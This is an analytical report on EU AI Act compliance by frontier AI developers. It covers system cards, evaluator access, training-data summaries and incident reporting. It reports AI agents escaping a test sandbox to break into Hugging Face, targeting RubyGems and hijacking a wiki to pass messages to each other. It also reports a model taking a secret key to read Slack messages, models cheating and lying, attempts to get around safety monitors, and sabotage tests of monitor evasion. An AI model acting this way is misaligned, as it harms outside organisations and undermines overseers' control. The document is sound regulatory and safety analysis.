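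SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, had better access. OpenAI gave it two versions of Astra with safeguards and one with biological refusals removed, which is close to what the Code requires for outside evaluators. The version without refusals scored 0.728 on a test of designing ways around DNA-order screening, compared with 0.726 for its predecessor. It also produced the first answer SecureBio had seen get full marks on that test, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be practical.

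Three days may be enough to repeat an existing test on a new model, but it is very little time to design a new test or investigate a surprising result. Apollo's conclusion is a good reason to doubt that its access was adequate for judging alignment. OpenAI may have given outside evaluators more time or access than the system card shows. If so, it would have to describe that in its Model Report.

### How hard did testers attack the safeguards?

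OpenAI tested o3's main biological safeguard, a monitoring model, on a fixed set of conversations. Red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours finding and flagging unsafe conversations, and the monitor blocked 98.7% of them in a simulation. OpenAI acknowledged that the test didn't account for people who try something else after being blocked.

OpenAI tested Astra with attackers that read the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it never gives dangerous help. One part of the automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computing power for the attackers.

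OpenAI also ran a fixed set of attacks. Astra resisted 97.3% of the high-risk biology attacks without outside filters, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For cyber attacks, the figures were 91.5% and 59.0%. The comparison is biased in Astra's favor because OpenAI's attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist attacks it saw in training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the training data.

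Four outside companies also attacked the complete system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. They could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, which ordinary users can't. OpenAI's own testers could also read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, and they found new ways to get help with exploits, which OpenAI then worked to block. The results are not directly comparable, but they support the Code's emphasis on access, because outside testers can miss a weakness when they cannot see enough of the system.

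In SecureBio's tests, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The stronger safeguards also reduced the share of harmless requests answered, from 99% to 95.3%.

AI developers were already having outsiders attack their safeguards before 2026. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic paid outside researchers to attack the filters it was preparing for the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI that they had given British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their filters. The testers found several weaknesses, including jailbreaks that worked on many different requests, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

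### Misaligned behaviour

The o3 card included some evidence of misaligned behaviour, mostly from outside testers. METR caught the model cheating on some of its tasks, and Apollo found that it sometimes broke its instructions and lied about it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, reported that the model deceived users in 2.1% of responses in real conversations, compared with 4.8% for o3. The EU duties had begun only five days earlier, so OpenAI must have done most of that work before they applied, although it knew they were coming.

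The Astra card has many more such tests. In one, a separate AI model blocks an action as unsafe, and the test measures whether the model being tested tries to get around the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In another, the model meets ordinary warnings such as access errors. Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned the answers.

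OpenAI also took 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff and had Astra redo the last step of each, with another AI model simulating the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 by Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

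This test is more realistic than an invented scenario, but not fully realistic. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it detected the test, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

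On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI added to the caveats in Astra's system card. It clarified that finding no failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh the good results against the remaining failures and the limits of monitoring. The clarification is welcome, but it came after customers had started using Astra.

### What OpenAI disclosed about internal use

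A model used inside a company can have access to training systems, security tools and the weights of other models. The Code requires a Model Report to describe how the company uses a model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send regulators summaries every quarter. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal use companies should include or make public.

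OpenAI's section on Astra is mostly about controls. Besides the monitoring and alignment tests it introduced that summer, the company encrypts saved versions of the model and limits who can access them. The monitoring system can alert staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI also restricted Astra's use for a period before letting more staff use it for coding. The company paused work that did not meet these requirements until it complied.

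Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose four kinds of information about internal models: their abilities, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who makes the rules. OpenAI discloses a lot about abilities and safeguards but much less about the other two. The card doesn't state what share of Astra's code changes a person reviews, how long the model usually works unsupervised or how many employees can use it. These facts would help outsiders estimate how much damage a failure could cause.

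Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about disclosure. Details of internal use could reveal research plans to competitors, and details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted auditors. Their paper shows that companies can publish such summaries, citing Anthropic's disclosure that staff using its Mythos Preview model reported being about four times as productive on average.

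The Code probably doesn't explain OpenAI's new section. The controls followed the Hugging Face break-in and the cyber finding, and OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for internal use at the "Critical" level.

### Why OpenAI judged Astra safe enough

OpenAI says that staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The card summarizes that report but omits details that could help attackers.

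Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI also defends releasing it because it broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in alignment tests. In one of its tests, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. That is a real improvement, but Sol's high rate makes it a weak standard for comparison, and doing better than Sol doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

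The argument also relies more on alignment tests as monitoring weakens. OpenAI recognises the problem and promises not to let its ability to monitor models decline further "beyond a limit" without new evidence that the models are aligned, but it has not yet published the limit.

OpenAI does not mention the AI Act or the Code in the main text of the Astra card. It justifies its decisions entirely with its Preparedness Framework. This is only weak evidence against EU influence, because the card is for the public and OpenAI has a separate document for the AI Office. But the card itself does not show that OpenAI ran any particular test because of the Code.

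### Why ordinary benchmarks are not enough

Developers could not have met the Code's standards by running more of the usual benchmarks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well six well-known benchmarks cover the abilities and tendencies that the Code tells companies to consider. They chose five that the industry used, based on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

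An AI model sorted the questions into 13 abilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. The researchers checked its labels against those that human experts had given a sample of 597 questions. On average across the benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

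This result is not very surprising, because a multiple-choice question about history or chemistry can hardly show whether a model would escape from a computer system. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding and maths benchmarks, and the six they studied did not include the specialised tests of dangerous abilities that developers were already running. The study therefore shows that general benchmarks can't provide the evidence the Code requires, but not that developers lacked such evidence.

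For these abilities, developers build tasks in which the model has to act, like OpenAI's sabotage tests on Astra. A related test uses 40 coding tasks and ten deliberately vulnerable sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain a model). While coding, Astra had to secretly break out and turn off a monitoring program. It sometimes got past a monitor that read only its reasoning, but never one that could also see its actions.

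OpenAI has five tests of how well a model can develop AI on its own. In one, the model has to find 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability. In another, the model gets five hours and one GPU to improve a small open model.

The Astra card has no test specifically for self-replication. The closest are sabotage tasks in which the model tries to transfer protected weights or start an unapproved copy of a model. These tasks cover important steps in self-replication, but not whether a model could keep itself running on outside computers.

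### Which changes came after August 2025?

Before August 2025, at least one of the three companies already had each of these practices: tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks; tests of safeguards and of misaligned behaviour; tests of model versions without refusals; human baselines; named outside testers; and same-day publication. For these practices, the question is whether the other companies have since adopted them. Google's fuller documentation for Gemini 3 Pro suggests that it has partly caught up.

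In November 2025, three months after the duties began, Google published a separate report with harm estimates and Anthropic promised regular sabotage reports. OpenAI's section on internal controls came a year after the duties began. All three fit the Code's requirements to some extent, but only Google's harm estimates match a requirement that had little precedent in the industry.

Companies had also sometimes decided for themselves which models needed a safety report. In April 2025, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune. Under the Code, a signatory must write a Model Report for any model in the systemic-risk tier, even if the company doesn't consider it a frontier model, but it doesn't have to make the report public.

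### What a longer card can and cannot prove

Anthropic's system cards have grown quickly, from about 120 pages for Opus 4 in May 2025 to 150 for Opus 4.5 in November (dave.engineer, 2025, *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*) and 232 for Opus 4.7 in April 2026 (All Things How, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*). OpenAI signed the same Code but published less that spring. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called its GPT 5.5 card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

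More capable models need longer cards even if the rules stay the same. OpenAI had no reason to describe safeguards for "Critical" hacking ability in April 2025, because o3 did not have it. But capability doesn't explain all of the growth. Opus 4.7's card was nearly twice as long as Opus 4's, even though both models were in the same safety tier.

A new section can also describe an old practice. OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of coding agents before it wrote about Astra, so the first detailed account of internal controls does not show when internal monitoring began. Conversely, a company can stop running a test without saying so, by leaving it out of the next card.

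Scores are hard to compare over time because companies replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI retired both tests it had used to decide whether models had reached "High" in cybersecurity. It also warns that many scores from different cards can't be compared because graders and data have changed. The Astra card mostly compares Astra's scores with those of models from 2026, so it can't show how much safer Astra is than o3.

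Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests either. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt or the length limit, was missing. Where a developer and an outside tester both reported on the same thing, the outside testers reported 16.6% of these details and the developers reported none.

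Reuel and colleagues studied benchmarks of all kinds and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party, though a company may have good reason to keep the questions in a bioweapons test secret. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. A single score from a developer, which is what most system cards offer, is therefore weaker evidence than its precision suggests.

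## How much of the compliance record can outsiders read?

The AI Act requires developers to publish only one compliance document, a summary of the data they used to train a model. Most large developers now publish these summaries, but those from the leading companies are vague. The rest of the record goes to the AI Office or stays with the company. The public sees only the parts of it that the company chooses to release, plus some summaries that the Code requires under certain conditions.

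### Who receives each document

The rules for signatories below come from the European Commission's full text of the Code.

| Document | AI Office | Companies that build on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | On request | The parts meant for them | No duty to publish |
| Safety and Security Framework | Unredacted copy, within five business days | No duty to share | Summary, under conditions |
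| Model Report | By launch, unredacted unless national security law prevents it | No duty to share | Summary, under conditions |
| Training-data summary | Public | Public | Always |

A signatory has to publish a summary of its Framework or of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to summarise a Model Report if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one that has already been through the full process. The company makes these judgements first, so a missing summary doesn't show that it has broken the Code.

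Even the AI Office may have to wait for a Model Report, because a company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office sees the Model Documentation Form only if it asks, and it can ask only for items strictly necessary for its work at that moment, so some completed forms may never leave the company.

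Companies that build on a model are entitled to part of the Form, and to answers to reasonable further questions, normally within 14 days. OpenAI doesn't post this documentation. Its help page *EU AI Act* directs European customers to a request form.

### What the Form contains, and what is already public

The Form covers a model's basic properties, distribution, permitted uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. How precise the details are depends on who receives them. The AI Office can get the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) to two significant figures, while companies building on the model get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion.

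*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence on which of these facts companies publish. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven of them are full signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral AI, OpenAI and WRITER. The table combines the index with the training-data summaries that companies have published since.

| Field in the Form | Who can receive it | What the seven signatories have published |
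|---|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited uses | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model | All seven publish them |
| Architecture and size | The same, with exact size for the AI Office only | Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI scored zero on model information |
| Types and sources of data | The same | Broad categories, in training-data summaries |
| Amount of training data | AI Office and national authorities | Exact or near-exact figures from IBM and WRITER; wide bands in the summaries |
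| Computing power used in training | AI Office and national authorities | IBM and WRITER only |
| Energy used in training | AI Office and national authorities | IBM and WRITER only |
| Reasons for the main design choices | AI Office and national authorities | No matching indicator in the index |

The index covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, so a company may have published more about a newer model. Even so, for most of the signatories with the most capable models, the Form would give the AI Office several basic facts that the public cannot look up.

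### Training-data summaries came late

In July 2025, the European Commission published a template for public summaries of training content, which its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". Developers had to start using it for new models about a week later. In December, the think tank Open Future found no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series models. OpenAI and Google had included only very brief descriptions of their data in model cards, according to its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published summaries using the template, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*.

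OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission could impose fines. The current summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July, although researchers had assessed an earlier version from June. OpenAI seems to have responded more to the threat of a fine than to the duty to publish.

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 80 summaries by December 2026 and graded 64 of them, according to the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. Each graded summary gets one grade for transparency and one for usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F.

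| Developer | Examples of models with a summary | Grades (transparency / usefulness) | Examples with none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | C+ / D+ | GPT-5.6 Sol, Sora 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | C / D+ | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 4 | C+ / C | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Veo 3.1 |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ / C+ | Nova 2 Sonic |
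| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 3 | C / C | Devstral 2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C / C | None listed |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C / D+ | None listed |
| IBM | None | – | Granite 4.1 and 4.2 |
| WRITER | None | – | Palmyra X5 and X6 |

Meta and xAI published summaries although neither signed the Code's transparency chapter, because the Act itself requires them. Most surprisingly, IBM and WRITER lack the required summary, even though they disclose a great deal voluntarily and were the two most open companies in the transparency index.

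The lab calls its list of 46 missing summaries preliminary, and some of the gaps may be less serious than they look. For example, WRITER released Palmyra X5 before August 2025, so it may have until August 2027 to publish a summary. The lab also says its biggest difficulty was finding the summaries, since companies publish them in different places and formats.

Summaries that use the template can still earn high grades. The small French developer Pleias, which signed the Code, received A+ on both measures for one of its summaries. Apertus, a model from the publicly backed Swiss AI Initiative, got an A and an A+.

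### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra's training data

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release, so this time OpenAI was not late. The document is seven pages long, and OpenAI answered nearly every question in some form.

The first part concerns quantity, for which the template has three size bands per type of data. Astra is in the top band for text, images, audio and video. For text, that means more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The band has no upper limit, so OpenAI would tick the same box for 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. Open Future, which had proposed precise figures, criticised the template for this in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

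OpenAI gave less detail about its sources. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages. Asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rights holders, it ticked "other" instead of "yes" or "no", and explained that it has broad partnerships that may include access to archives. It also obtained private datasets from other third parties, and describes these datasets only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

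The template also has a field for the most relevant domain names that the company's crawler visited, and calls for the top 10% of domains. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (MLex) reported that the scope of this requirement confused developers from the start. OpenAI's answer lists categories, such as academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", but no domain names. It is hard to see how that could satisfy the requirement, whatever its exact scope.

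Some answers are more informative. OpenAI trained Astra partly on conversations with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' privacy settings, and on synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It collected some data as late as 6 August 2026, less than a month before release. Its crawler follows robots.txt, and OpenAI uses a US government list of piracy sites to help decide which sites to exclude. The Code's copyright chapter refers to sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers, but OpenAI doesn't mention using a European list.

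OpenAI gives the crawling period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, but the company did not exist until December 2015. It may be counting older crawls by someone else, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

A newspaper publisher reading all this would learn how to block OpenAI's crawler in future, but not whether OpenAI had trained Astra on its articles. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the summaries as partly meant to help people exercise their copyright and data-protection rights, so this omission is a serious failing.

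### Did companies become less transparent?

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the first edition's average of 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Among the companies scored in both years, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral AI's by 37. Only IBM and WRITER improved significantly.

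Wan and colleagues rebuilt the index between editions, so the fall is much less informative than it looks. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and nine stayed the same. Several became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by stating that its model generated text, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A few changes made points easier to earn, such as asking companies for their five largest data sources instead of all of them.

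DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney also entered the index for the first time, and all four scored below the average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The decline matters because companies had raised their 2024 scores by publishing new information in their reports. Mistral AI and Anthropic submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of Mistral's steep drop in score.

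Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but not its 2025 model. Still, the index is better evidence of poor disclosure in 2025 than of a decline.

Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models. The Code can't have caused much of this difference, since the models came out before it was final, although companies could still add information until the autumn. Scores also varied widely among signatories. Mistral AI signed the whole Code but was among the three lowest-scoring companies, which averaged 15 points. On basic information about the model itself, three non-signatories, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, each scored 75%, while Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI scored zero. Anyone can download the three non-signatories'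 models, so these details would be hard to keep secret.

### Can a company comply without revealing much?

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that data transparency requirements can fall short in three ways. The required information may not match the goal, regulators may be unable to check it, and even accurate information may not change what developers do or what the public understands.

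The Astra summary illustrates the first problem. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on her book needs a way to search the training data. A general description of the data can't give her an answer, however honest it is. She can't settle the question by prompting the finished model either, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) makes the related complaint that these laws leave the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems hidden. The Code does cover some of those reasons, since its Form has a field for how and why a company made its key design choices in training, with a recommended length of 200 words. However, only the AI Office and national authorities can receive the answer.

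The same objection applies to safety documents. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Code lets companies decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so judgement calls can look like technical necessities. Her example is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as correct answers when it measured dangerous knowledge. She wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points where developers make such choices and to require them to explain each choice. This is not her strongest example, because OpenAI published the scores both with and without the adjustment. Her proposal would be more useful where a company publishes only its conclusion.

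Defenders of the Code can say that the confidential file was never meant for the public. A regulator can read about security weaknesses, dangerous test results and trade secrets that no company could safely post online, and EU law requires it to keep them confidential. It can also compare companies and ask for more samples when a test result looks odd. The AI Office has begun to use its position as regulator. Mätzler reports that its first formal requests included extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

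This argument is a good defence of confidential Model Reports, but it is weak for training-data summaries, which exist so that outsiders can act on them. It also depends on the AI Office having enough staff and expertise to question what it receives, and outsiders can't judge whether it does from documents they never see.

### Two ways to misread the public record

Someone comparing only public documents can easily miss a real change. OpenAI's public framework has no risk tiers for manipulation, but the version it sends to the AI Office may have them. A company could also have started calculating probabilities of harm, or given an executive the power to block a release, and recorded this only in its unpublished Framework or a Model Report.

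A well-written compliance document isn't evidence of new behaviour. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before enforcement began, describes how the company has strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework". Much of the supporting detail concerns things it has done "for years", such as testing models before release and publishing system cards. OpenAI doesn't identify any model test or safeguard that it introduced because of the Code.

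Independent evaluators could help correct both mistakes, since they see more than the public and don't write the company's announcements. But Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, citing concerns about trade secrets, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Under the Code, however, when a signatory attaches an evaluator's report to its Model Report, the evaluator is supposed to keep control over whether the findings become public.

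## How have incident reporting and enforcement worked so far?

OpenAI reported its most serious known safety incident of 2026 to the AI Office. It did not report another incident, which outside researchers made public four months after it happened. Legal experts disagree about how far the duty to report covers such events. The European Commission has responded with requests for information, but by early December 2026 it had announced no fines, binding orders or formal model evaluations under its new powers.

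### The duty to report

Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office along with possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. An incident can count as serious even if it led only indirectly to one of the harms in the Act's definition. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

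In September 2025, the Commission drafted guidance on serious incidents under Article 73, a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). On 4 November 2025, it published a template that helps providers of general-purpose models write an incident report but doesn't help them decide whether they have to file one (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

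The Code sets deadlines for the initial report. They run from the moment a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What happened | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
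| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A company must also report if it has good reason to suspect, but has not confirmed, that its model caused the harm. It updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, then has 60 days to send a final report with an analysis of the causes. The Code states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

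The five-day category covers cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the harms in the Act's definition. Under the Code's glossary, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading. A signatory could therefore argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach also caused one of the listed harms.

The Code has a second category, the near miss, for situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. Signatories don't have to report each one, but Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that near misses can oblige a company to reassess its Safety and Security Framework or update a Model Report.

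### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to restrict their internet access. The models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them pass the test.

The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July and says OpenAI did not notice it for days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models were responsible and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*).

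Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office. If the Code's five-day deadline applied, the initial report was due by 26 July at the latest, a week before the Commission could impose fines.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave in August. By that account, OpenAI discovered before the break-in that its models were sharing ways around their restrictions. It stopped them, but the behaviour resumed within two days and eventually led to the break-in. OpenAI found the original problem because of an unrelated outage, not through its monitoring. This looks like the kind of near miss that should prompt a company to reassess its risks.

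Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

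### RubyGems and the German wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software packages. The public learned of this only on 11 September, when independent security researchers published their findings. The researchers said the agents had, among other things, tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

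A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv a week later that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. By then OpenAI had known about the incident for at least five days, even if it first heard of it from the researchers. It had missed a deadline only if the incident counted as serious.

In a third case, sources still conflict on whether OpenAI filed an incident report. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI confirmed this publicly on 5 September. Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Reuters that OpenAI had filed a report about the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He would not say when the report arrived. But Euractiv wrote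 on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident.

### Does the duty cover models in testing?

The main legal objection is that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, of the think tank CEP, concludes that the Hugging Face incident probably fell outside the duty to report because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. He considers this a structural gap, since companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. He contrasts it with aviation, where independent investigators also examine accidents on test flights.

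His argument has a factual weakness because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that OpenAI had to secure that model and report serious incidents involving it.

The Commission told Tech Policy Press that providers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risk "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code likewise commits signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". According to Faisal, Commission officials also believe the research exemption stops protecting a company once its test has effects outside the laboratory.

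This is a sensible aim for a safety law, but a company could challenge it in court. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Act is product legislation centred on when a company places something on the market, and a voluntary code can't widen the Act's scope.

In a Lawfare analysis, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. It would be harder to apply the Act to a break-in that involved only unreleased models, even if it did as much damage.

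### How serious does an incident have to be?

A company could also accept that the Act covers testing but argue that not enough harm resulted. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, though OpenAI's agents downloaded private code, according to Faisal. That could qualify as harm to property, but the Act doesn't specify how much harm counts as serious.

The RubyGems case is harder to judge because OpenAI and the researchers disagree about what happened. On OpenAI's account, its agents did nothing harmful and there was nothing to report. The researchers say the agents attempted an attack, but even that might be only a near miss if the agents did no serious damage. Euractiv and Soares both say the law required a report, but the spokesperson's reported comments establish only that none had arrived. Euractiv also acknowledges that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before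 it must be reported.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly and reporting only its worst incident, but this doesn't fit the facts if Reuters is right about the wiki. Hennis argues that the wiki incident was below the legal threshold because it caused no deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure or obvious serious harm to property. If Reuters and Hennis are both right, OpenAI reported an incident it didn't have to report and left out a potentially worse one.

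Until the Commission clarifies the reporting threshold, the number of reports it receives will depend partly on how cautious each company's lawyers are. A company that files more reports may have more incidents, or it may look harder for them and disclose more.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Besides demanding information, the Commission can now evaluate a model itself or appoint someone to do so. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with a company before ordering it to reduce risks or recall a model, and can make the company's promises in that dialogue binding.

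The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine companies that give it false, incomplete or misleading information.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | Commission spokesperson says it could recall models in extreme cases |
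| 14 October | Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents |
| By 24 November | Commission asks both companies for further details |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations are in preparation |

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent the first requests that week, which fits the date of 24 August given by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Another account dates them to 29 August, but this can't be right because the Euractiv report appeared three days earlier.

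The requests had two strands. On safety, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models:

- how they protect their models and infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that these developers had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions.

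She also said that the safety requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. The AI Office was therefore not necessarily satisfied with the companies it left out of the first round, and a request doesn't mean that a company is suspected of anything. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and can then fine the company for failing to answer.

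The tone hardened in September, when Regnier said, after a series of reports about OpenAI's agents, that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had judged that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

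The Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. The answers on changed practices would be some of the best evidence on the effects of the incidents, and possibly of the rules, but the companies send them to the regulator in confidence.

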